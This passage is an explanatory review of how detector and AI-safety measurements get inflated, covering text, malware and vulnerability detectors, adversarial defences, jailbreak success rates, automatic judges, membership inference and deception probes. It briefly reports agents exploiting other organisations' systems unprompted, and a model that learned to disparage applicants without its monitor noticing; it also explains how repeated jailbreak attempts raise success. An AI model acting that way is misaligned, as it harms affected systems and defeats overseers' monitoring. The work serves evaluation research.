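Most of these tests use text that is entirely human or entirely AI, but much real writing is a mix. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 it had labelled human. The two tools disagreed on 118 articles. GPTZero labelled as human 108 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled AI-written, more than a fifth. Nobody knows who wrote the articles, so either tool could be wrong. Both detectors are almost perfect on clean test passages, but they disagree too often for both to be almost perfect on these articles.

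Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as AI writing. Desai and colleagues labelled any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of 2% of the words. In a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2 gave the same label to 81% of such texts, compared with 96.5% of fully AI-written ones. A teacher who allows grammar correction might also not count many of the remaining 19% as AI writing.

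A detector's false positive rate also depends on how its users treat "mixed" verdicts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on real application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI". But when the researchers counted "mixed" labels as AI use and accepted GPTZero's less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate rose tenfold. If a university chooses a detector for its low published error rate but investigates every "mixed" essay, the published rate doesn't apply to the way it uses the detector.

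### Telling a sound claim from an inflated one

Pangram advertises 99.98% accuracy, according to Indicator. An accuracy figure is of little use on its own, because accuracy depends on the mix of cases, as it did for the spam filter. The US Federal Trade Commission has challenged one company, Workado, over an accuracy claim for its text detector.

A sound claim about a detector gives the false positive and false negative rates separately, along with the cut-off used and the number of genuine items tested. It also includes when the fakes were made and which tools made them. For a video detector, the most important detail is whether the test included fakes from generators released after the detector was last trained. None of the FaceForensics++ detectors could have passed that check, however many older datasets their papers listed. The best evidence comes from outsiders who collect material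 the vendor hasn't seen, as Chandra and colleagues did.

Text detectors did better than video detectors partly because the successful text detectors are commercial products that their makers keep updating, while most of the failed video detectors are fixed versions trained on 2019 data. Commercial deepfake detectors also did much better than academic ones, especially on images. Because products are updated, a result for one is good evidence only about the version tested, and even a fair test needs repeating as new generators appear.

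An organisation can fairly easily measure how often a detector wrongly flags genuine material. A university can run the detector on its students' essays from before ChatGPT, and check the results for non-native speakers separately. A broadcaster can do the same with its archive footage. Measuring how many fakes the detector misses is harder, because it requires fakes made with the tools that deceivers currently use.

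## Security detectors and defences, tested again

Security tools face opponents who change their methods to avoid detection. Audits by Arp and colleagues and by Evertz and colleagues found at least one methodological flaw in every security paper they checked. Retests show that such flaws can greatly inflate results, as several kinds of tool lost most of their reported performance.

### Malware and intrusion detectors

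Malware is software written to do harm, such as an app that steals passwords. Papers on detecting Android malware had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99, which would make detection almost a solved problem. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016.

Earlier tests had mostly ignored when each app appeared. Malware comes in families of near-copies, so if researchers split their apps at random, most of the malware in the test set has relatives in the training set. In real use, a detector also has to detect families that appeared after its training. To imitate this, Pendlebury and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years.

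They also varied the proportion of malware. Estimates for Android range from 6% to 19% of apps, but MaMaDroid's best published score came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malware. Raising the proportion raises F1 even if the detector stays the same, because the test contains fewer genuine apps to flag by mistake. The spam filter described earlier had an F1 of 0.71 when 10% of the mail was spam. With the same error rates and 90% spam, its F1 would be 0.89.

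The table shows F1 scores for both detectors when the training and test sets contain the same proportion of malware. The last column gives the score of a program that flags every app.

| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid | Flagging every app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates mixed, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Dates mixed, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
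| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

With a realistic 10% malware, putting the apps in time order cut Drebin's score by a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. With 90% malware, time order seems to make almost no difference, but only because a detector that flags every app already scores 0.95.

The errors also changed which detector looked best. MaMaDroid had the best published scores, but it came last when scores were averaged over the 24 months of the realistic test, with 0.32 against 0.58 for Drebin and 0.64 for a neural network. Even these scores may be somewhat high, because Pendlebury and colleagues left out the ambiguous apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged, about 13% of the collection they drew from.

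Detectors still lose accuracy on newer apps. *Moirae* (2026) tested older detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, and the accuracy of one fell from 92% on apps from 2017 to 62% on apps from 2021. *Moirae* proposes a rival method that stayed between 87% and 92%, but it relies on general-purpose AI models, which were presumably trained after 2021 and may have learned about malware from the test period. Proposing a rival also gave the researchers a reason to show the older detectors failing. But *LAMDA* (2025), which introduces a dataset instead of a detector, found the same sharp decline in four common types of model on apps from as late as 2025.

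*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the original study, found that retraining may not be enough to keep detectors performing consistently over time. Most researchers can't check for this problem because most security datasets are single snapshots without usable dates, according to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*.

Network intrusion detectors have the same base-rate problem as deepfake detectors, but worse, because attacks are so rare. If a company's network handles a million connections a day and 100 of them belong to an attack, a detector that catches 99% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

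Language models might help by sorting the alarms, but the evidence is weak. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, cites one vendor's report that 80% of its system's detections were correct over 120 days of real use. That figure doesn't count the attacks the system missed. In one scenario from another study the survey cites, AI sorting missed at least 40% of the alarms caused by attacks.

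### Detectors of software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on finding vulnerabilities with machine learning. In 88% of them, the task was to decide whether a single function (a short, self-contained block of code) is vulnerable. The datasets for this task have three serious problems.

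Many labels in vulnerability datasets are wrong. Most of these datasets start from fixes that programmers made to real software, and label every function that a security fix changed as vulnerable. But one fix often changes several functions. If a programmer repairs a function by giving it an extra input, every function that calls it has to change too, and the dataset will label them all as vulnerable. Two security researchers spent over 150 hours checking 300 functions with that label, 100 from each of three popular datasets. They found that only 39 of the 100 from BigVul were vulnerable, compared with 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul.

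These proportions depend on the reviewers' criteria. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that only 24% of the labels in a sample of 50 from Devign were correct. Because the labelling errors follow a pattern, a model can score well by learning which functions programmers tend to edit during a fix. Random errors would normally lower its score.

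The datasets also contain duplicates. Ding and colleagues found that, ignoring spacing, 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set had an exact copy in its training set. In another dataset, CVEfixes, the figure was 18.9%.

The third problem is missing context. One function in DiverseVul divides by a number that it receives from elsewhere in the program, and crashes if that number is zero. Whether the number can be zero depends on code the model doesn't see. Risse and colleagues found that all 151 of the truly vulnerable functions in their sample were vulnerable only because of code outside the function. They also examined 90 functions labelled secure, and for 82 of them they could invent a surrounding program that would make the function vulnerable.

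The task still isn't hopeless, because a function without safety checks may be more likely to be vulnerable than one with them. To find out how models could score as high as 0.96, Risse and colleagues trained a simple model only on how often each word appeared in a function, with no information about the order of the code. The last column below again gives the score for flagging every function, calculated from the share labelled vulnerable in each dataset.

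| Dataset | Best published F1 | Word counts only | Flagging every function |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

On BigVul, a model can achieve most of the best published score without analysing what the code does. Devign is also a weak test, because the best published score on it is barely above the score for flagging everything as vulnerable. Word counts were useless on DiverseVul, so the published models must have used something else, though not necessarily signs of real vulnerabilities.

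Ding and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul. They merged four older datasets, removed the duplicates, and labelled a function vulnerable only if a security fix had changed no other function or if the official description of the flaw pointed to it. They kept the newest code for testing. The language model StarCoder2, trained on BigVul, had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul's test set and 3.09% on PrimeVul's. Training it on PrimeVul instead raised its F1 on PrimeVul's test set only to 18.05%.

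StarCoder2's accuracy went up slightly, from 96.2% on BigVul to 97.1% on PrimeVul, because vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul. A detector that never flagged anything would have been right 97.3% of the time on PrimeVul. The rarity also explains only a small part of the fall in F1. If the model's true and false positive rates had stayed the same, its F1 would have dropped to roughly 57%. The rest of the fall must come from the cleaner labels, the removal of duplicates and the newer code, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

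Larger models of the time were no better. When Ding and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of nearly identical functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, it labelled both correctly no more often than random guessing would.

Later studies confirmed the pattern. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) compared two models, and the one that scored higher on its own dataset's test data did worse on BenchVul, a new hand-checked set with equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions, where guessing would get about half right. The model trained on BigVul scored 0.776 on BigVul's test data and 0.519 on BenchVul. The model trained on the researchers' own, cleaner dataset scored 0.584 on that dataset's test data and 0.767 on BenchVul.

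Neither BenchVul score shows how well a model would do on ordinary code, because Li and colleagues chose functions that a reader can judge without context. They raised the score to 0.874 by adding AI-written examples to the training data. The same AI system wrote some of BenchVul's test examples, so part of that gain may come from the model learning that system's style.

*From Lab to Reality* (2025) likewise found that models did best on the dataset they were trained on, and that their scores on other datasets fell by widely varying amounts. Tests made from artificial code can be easier still. *OpenAnt* (2026) notes that the Juliet Test Suite, a standard collection of over 80,000 cases, gives the type of flaw in the file names. *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes an early detector whose alarms were reported to be correct 87% of the time. When other researchers ran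 it on real software, only 11% of its alarms were correct, and after retraining on real code, 18% were.

### What AI can find now

Frontier models can find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software, so these failures don't describe what AI can do today. Lbath and colleagues conclude that by October 2025, AI agents had found, proved and patched real vulnerabilities without human help. In 2026, independent security firms assessed 1,752 findings by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released only to selected organisations, and confirmed 90.6% of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, did about as well on one company's code, where 94.5% of its reports were true. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in other organisations' systems, although nobody had directed them to.

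The newer systems do a different task. An agent can read the whole program, so it has the context that the older models lacked. It can also run the program to show that a flaw is real, which Risse and colleagues had proposed as one alternative to labelling individual functions. A demonstration is much better evidence than a benchmark score because the people who maintain the software can check it.

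The confirmed share measures the precision of the reports, but nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the agents miss. The share also varies a great deal with who is using the AI and how. In 2025, only about 5% of the reports sent to the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, proved valid, but in 2026 one of the maintainers described a stream of high-quality reports.

Public vulnerability records are consistent with the claim that AI has changed the field. Organisations published 89,749 from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, but most don't name any tool, so we can't tell from them how much of the increase is due to AI.

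The older literature now misleads risk assessors about both defence and attack. Its inflated scores made defenders' tools look better than they were. Assessors who read its retests as a description of current AI will also greatly underestimate what attackers can do.

### Defences of image classifiers

A malware detector's test set can become outdated within a few years, but a defence against deliberate attacks can fail the day it is published, because an attacker can study it for weaknesses.

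The longest record of this concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. An altered photo of a cat may look unchanged to a person, while an image classifier labels it a truck. To make such an image, an attacker usually calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker then changes the pixels slightly to increase the error, and repeats the process many times.

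A defence can stop this procedure without making the classifier any more reliable. If it adds randomness or abrupt jumps to the calculation, the gradient no longer indicates which changes to an image would fool the classifier, and the standard attack fails. Images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker who has another way to estimate the right changes will find them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference in 2018 depended on this effect. They defeated six completely and one partially, under the same limits on the attacker that each paper had set. Against their attacks, four of the seven defences left the classifier with 0% accuracy and two others with 5% and 9%. (Some papers had combined the defence with other protection, and these figures are for the defence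 alone.)

The two defences that didn't depend on the effect both used adversarial training, which means including adversarial examples in the training data. The better one kept 47% accuracy under attack. A standard classifier reaches roughly 95% on unaltered images of the same kind, but the defence was still a real improvement, and the attacks didn't contradict the claims made for it.

Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. Almost no papers did this in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one. They had picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so their result doesn't estimate the share of all published defences that would fail. But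 they reported results for every defence they had initially selected, and in all but one case the defence's authors agreed that the attack worked.

The earlier tests had failed mainly because researchers reused an attack that had beaten a previous defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technology, and their attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. But no single attack would have beaten all 13 defences, and the team concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing.

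A checklist doesn't solve the problem either. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a useless gradient and cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of the signs as proven. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass the checklist and still depend on making the gradient useless.

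A defence has to be tested by someone who is trying to defeat it. Passing a fixed set of old attacks shows only that the defence stops those attacks, and a real attacker will choose whichever method works best against it. The designers are badly placed to do this test alone, since they have usually fixed every weakness they could think of. Even a skilled outsider's failure to break the defence is limited evidence that it works because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while its defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A failed attack is stronger evidence when the attacker had more skill, time and knowledge of the system.

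The problem has persisted from image classifiers to the models now in use that handle both text and images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence for these newer models yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

### From a defence claim to a risk estimate

A simple risk estimate multiplies the threat by the residual exposure, which is the share of attacks that get past the defences:

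successful attacks = attempted attacks × share that get through

Suppose a website's operator expects 1,000 adversarial images a month, and a paper reports that the site's image filter classifies 90% of such images correctly. The operator will expect 100 to get through. If the true figure is 0%, as it was for four of the ICLR defences, all 1,000 will. An adversarially trained filter with a correctly reported accuracy of 47% would let 530 through, but it would have looked like the worse choice next to the reported 90%.

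The factor of ten applies only if every attacker is as capable as Athalye and colleagues and has full access to the filter. If only one image in ten came from such an attacker, and the filter worked as claimed on the rest, 190 would get through. That number could rise quickly once someone published the method or sold a tool that used it.

A small error in a defence's reported success rate matters most when that rate is close to 100%. A defence that stops 95% of attacks instead of the reported 99% lets through five times as many. These errors multiply when defences are combined. Two independent filters that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through 1%, but if each really stops 50%, they let through 25%. If the same trick defeats both filters, the second adds no protection.

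An assessor who doubles the number of attacks but understates the exposure tenfold will still predict only a fifth of the successful attacks.

The exposure term is mostly guesswork for attacks by AI. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 measures proposed in response to AI that finds vulnerabilities. The best-supported were established practices, such as writing software in languages that rule out common memory errors. They found no test of any of the 15 against an AI attacker.

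Finding more vulnerabilities also doesn't reduce exposure until someone fixes them. By November 2026, software maintainers had fixed 464 (25%) of 1,871 vulnerabilities that a security firm had reviewed and Anthropic had then reported to them. Some of the reports may have been too recent to act on. But at that rate, three-quarters of vulnerabilities would stay open to attack even if a tool found all of them.

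## Measurements of how safe a language model is

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and researchers test this training with jailbreaks, which reword or disguise a request so that the model complies. Other safety researchers try to work out which texts a model learned from, or whether it is deceiving its user. All of this work has some of the same problems as applied papers, including mismatched comparisons, test sets that give away the answer, and unreliable labels.

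### One attempt or fifty

A jailbreak paper usually reports an attack success rate. The name suggests the share of attempts that work. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that it is normally the share of harmful requests that the attacker got the model to answer, and that papers allow very different numbers of attempts per request. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

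1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt at an attack has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. Two papers could therefore correctly report success rates of 5% and 92% for the same attack on the same model, if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed fifty.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a well-cited paper that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one, GCG, on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. The new method drew 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising, while GCG refined its wording over 500 rounds and then drew only one answer. Even a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success over 392 attempts. The two figures therefore don't show which method is better.

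When requests differ, applying the formula to the average success rate can overstate how often repeated attempts succeed. An average of 5% per attempt gives 92% over fifty attempts only if every request has a 5% chance. If half the requests have a 10% chance and the other half never work, the average is still 5%, but fifty attempts at each request will succeed on only about half of them.

This unevenness affected the results of a test by Chouldechova and colleagues, who put 100 requests to Llama 2 models 49 times under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a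 small one, which is often enough for a request to succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

An earlier study compared 17 jailbreaks on 160 requests, with about 50 attempts at each. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the same requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the earlier study scored 88% on that model, and many of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges of success, so a gap of five points means little. Still, if a jailbreak doesn't clearly beat repeating the plain request, its score isn't evidence that the disguise helps.

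The 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but some weren't harmful. One, for example, asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not violate it in two, and be borderline in seven. A model that answers such requests will look unsafe on this test even though its answers aren't harmful.

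The rate a risk assessor should use depends on the attacker. Someone who has downloaded a model can try as often as they like, so a single-attempt success rate of 5% would badly understate the danger. That rate might be about right for a service that closes an account after one harmful request. An attacker who makes fifty attempts also has to recognise the good answer among the bad ones, which may be difficult for a novice.

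### Automatic judges

Jailbreak researchers often collect thousands of answers, so they use a program to decide which ones are harmful. Many early programs mostly checked whether the model had refused. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time, but the answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

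Five people rated 1,361 answers to jailbreak attempts on four models, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and the researchers compared these ratings with those of several automatic judges.

| Judge | Average error compared with people | Agreement with people's ranking of jailbreaks (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR | +0.15 | 0.25 |
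| OpenAI moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The phrase search overstated success by almost half the scale, and its ranking of the jailbreaks tended to be the reverse of people's. StrongREJECT, the team's own judge, does better because it also considers whether an answer would be useful:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

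Here "refused" is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A model that agrees to help but offers nothing specific or convincing scores 0.

Useless answers are common partly because jailbreaks make models less capable. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to harmless exam questions, and the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to lower GPT-4o's score. They found a similar pattern in Dolphin, which has no safety training, so refusals couldn't have been the cause.

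The models were still easy to jailbreak. The strongest single method had an average score above 0.7 on each of three models. An attacker who used the best of the 37 methods for each request would have averaged at least 0.95, although taking the highest of 37 scores also favors those the judge mistakenly set too high.

Even the better judges can fail badly on the answers that matter most. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 answers that a version of the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. The paper's counts and percentages are inconsistent about how many were actually harmful. The counts, which give 1,437 (22%), are probably right, because the paper notes that more severe ratings were rarer. If so, nearly four in five flags were false alarms. Other judges couldn't reliably tell which of the flagged answers were harmful either. JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and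 0.64 (0.5 is chance) on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack.

The title is somewhat exaggerated, because the sample contained only answers that one judge had already flagged. It therefore left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. These judges would score much better on an ordinary mix of answers.

A judge with high overall accuracy can still produce a badly inflated success rate. An attack called Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If the judge wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless answers, it will flag about ten out of 10,000, and the attack will almost certainly count as a success even when every answer is harmless. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the share of flags that were correct, and Best-of-N fell from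 the highest rate to the lowest. This correction is rough and may go too far, because when the judge flags several answers to a request, only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to have worked.

Judges can also make one model look safer than another. If a model truly complies with a share α of requests, then on average

reported rate = true positive rate × α + false positive rate × (1 − α)

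Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both give harmful answers half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of each model's answers. On the first model, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the reported rate of harmful answers is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the reported rate is 46%. The second model looks considerably safer, but only the judge's mistakes differ. Something like this happened with Claude 2.1, when two judges often mistook its safe answers for harmful ones but rarely made that mistake with other models.

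### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference means testing whether a model was trained on a particular text. People use it to look for private or copyrighted material in training data, to detect benchmark contamination, and to check "unlearning", which is meant to remove specific information from a trained model. Many methods rely on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it was trained on.

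To test such a method, researchers need texts the model learned from (members) and similar texts it didn't (non-members). Companies rarely disclose their training data, so researchers often used dates to separate the two groups. In WikiMIA, a popular test set, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and the non-members are pages from after the start of 2023.

WikiMIA is flawed because a reader can often tell which of its pages were in a model's training data without knowing anything about the model. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" methods that never query the model. One found the latest date in each text and guessed that the text was in the training data if that date fell before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 52% of the training texts in WikiMIA, while the best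 published method identified 43%. Another blind method, which considered only which words appeared, identified 95%.

They beat the published methods on all eight test sets they tried, including these five:

| Test set | Measure | Best published method | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found, at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg | Members found, at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
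| LAION-MI | Members found, at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |

The researchers who built some of these test sets had tried to avoid the problem. The Gutenberg set included only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had added the non-members to its website later, after changing the format of its prefaces, so whether a link ended in ".html" or ".htm" could reveal which group a book belonged to. Another team compared scientific papers from only a month apart, February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or one other telltale term.

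Das and colleagues trained most of the blind methods on labelled examples from the same test sets, which gave them some advantage. On Temporal Wiki, the blind and published methods were practically tied. These results mean that the published methods' scores on these tests are no evidence that the methods learn anything from the model, although they may do so.

Journals and conferences were slow to apply this lesson. EMNLP 2024, a leading conference for language research, gave a best-paper award to a paper on a membership inference method that had been tested on patents from different periods. *Reassessing EMNLP 2024's Best Paper*, published in ICLR Blogposts, reports that on Wikipedia text with no difference in dates, the method's AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.60 on three models, compared with 0.7 and higher in the original paper. A second test used two sets of text, one older than the other,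 that were not in the models' training data. The method should have scored 0.5 but scored between 0.64 and 0.69, so it was apparently responding to something other than membership.

Researchers have since designed fairer tests. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used models whose developers had published the order of the training data and saved copies of the model during training. For a copy saved partway through, it compared texts the model had already seen with texts that came later in the same shuffled order. Blind methods scored about 0.5 on this test, as they should. Six published methods also scored about 0.5 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their 30 AUROCs were all between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing.

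Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got somewhat better results from larger models in *OLMo-Detect*. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. Two of the 18 methods tied for the best average AUROC, 0.68. One of them compares how well the model predicts a text with how well file-compression software can shrink it. This method averaged 0.59 on text from the main stage of training and 0.78 on text from a later stage that included curated maths problems. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, some AUROCs changed by as much as 0.42.

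More powerful membership inference attacks train many extra models for comparison, which takes a very large amount of compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found that one of these attacks, LiRA, works on language models, but with AUROCs below 0.7 in practical settings. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* concludes that LiRA is less effective than earlier work suggested.

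An AUROC of 0.68 is far too low to show that a particular document was in a model's training data. The failures are mildly reassuring for privacy, since these attacks reveal less than the papers claimed, but they are a problem for anyone who uses the methods to audit a model. An auditor who can't recognise training data will miss a leaked benchmark or material the model was supposed to forget, and may wrongly conclude that neither is present.

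### Detectors of deception

Some researchers worry that an advanced model might deliberately mislead its developers, for instance by behaving well only during tests. They hope to detect this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers inside a model as it produces an answer. They train the probe on answers labelled "honest" or "deceptive" to tell the two apart.

In an early study, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for detecting deceptive answers. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. They nevertheless considered it too weak to be a robust defence.

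Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that scores like these are hard to interpret because nobody has enough clear examples of strategic deception, a deliberate attempt to create a false belief to achieve something. They give several reasons why examples may be labelled wrongly.

A model may give a misleading answer without planning to, much as an opossum plays dead by reflex. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The model may have planned this, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. To tell which, researchers would have to test how its behaviour changes across many related situations.

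The model may also be role-playing. MASK, a benchmark of honesty, includes a scenario in which a secret service agent hides a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a passage of fiction that included a description of the agent's posture. The reply is dishonest by MASK's rules, but a novelist who writes a lying character isn't deceiving the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher. The question itself may have suggested that answer, so it is only weak evidence of how Gemini interpreted the prompt when it wrote the scene.

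A prompt can change what a model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. But Gemini almost always abandoned its MASK characters when they told it to stop role-playing, so its claim to be Qwen may have been an honest mistake. Yet many test sets label an answer deceptive because it contradicts what the model said in another context. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) still uses data labelled this way, including questions that a model answers correctly in a neutral setting and wrongly in a harmful one.

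A probe could score 0.99 by recognising fiction or obedience to instructions, and still miss a model that was really scheming. Mislabelled data caused the same problem for software-flaw detectors, but experts could correct those labels by reading the code.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could build detectors for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could also take labels from the reasoning many models write before they answer. This works when a model writes down a plan to deceive, but it labels any unwritten deception as honest, and a probe might learn only to recognise the written plan.

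Probes trained on simple lies may still work on strategic deception, since models often generalise better than expected. Smith and colleagues accept this but object that nobody can currently test it, and that a developer would want such a test before halting a release because of a probe's warning. Researchers are now comparing probes on more varied material. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares different types of deception across ten datasets and favours detectors aimed at particular types. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) retested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts, and emphasises their failures on role-play and their reliance on irrelevant cues.

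### Claims that outsiders can't check

Outside researchers found most of these errors because they had access to the prompts, data or models. They often lack that access when a company claims that its newest model is safe enough to release. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that researchers in most of machine learning expect more openness for more consequential claims, but that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. They call this an "evidential inversion".

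Some researchers contrast image recognition, where teams share code, models and a fixed test set, with a typical company statement that outside testers found no dangerous increase in users' ability to make biological weapons. The company rarely publishes the test procedure or explains how large an increase would have counted as dangerous. The contrast is plausible, but it is based on these researchers' own ranking of types of claim, not on a count of published claims.

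They also cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports an average of 37 in the first edition in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that individual companies became more secretive, because the 2025 edition changed some of the criteria and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. But the index also found that companies tend to publish the results of their safety tests without enough detail for others to reproduce them or to judge how far the training and test data overlap, which supports the Oxford argument.

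Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was relatively open. The company published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute did its own evaluation. But Vishwarupe and colleagues note that important parts of the risk assessment were redacted, and that outsiders couldn't reproduce the tests behind the safety claims.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A full set of prompts for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, together with the answers that scored well, could guide someone who wants to make one. Publishing a test can also contaminate it, because its questions may end up in models' training data.

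Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that some material must stay private. They propose that authors list every safety claim in a paper, state exactly which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and assign each claim to one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What authors must provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules and model version | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
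| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for reviewers and a public summary | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | A public explanation of why | Background only, not a claim that a model is below a danger threshold |

Under the proposal, a panel of five to seven academics and staff from government AI safety institutes would review safety tests in confidence. Medical ethics boards already review patients' records this way, and security teams examine software flaws before anyone announces them. Panel members couldn't review work by anyone they had collaborated with in the previous five years. If a company wouldn't show its evidence even to this panel, it could still describe the test, but it couldn't use the result to argue that the model was safe to release.

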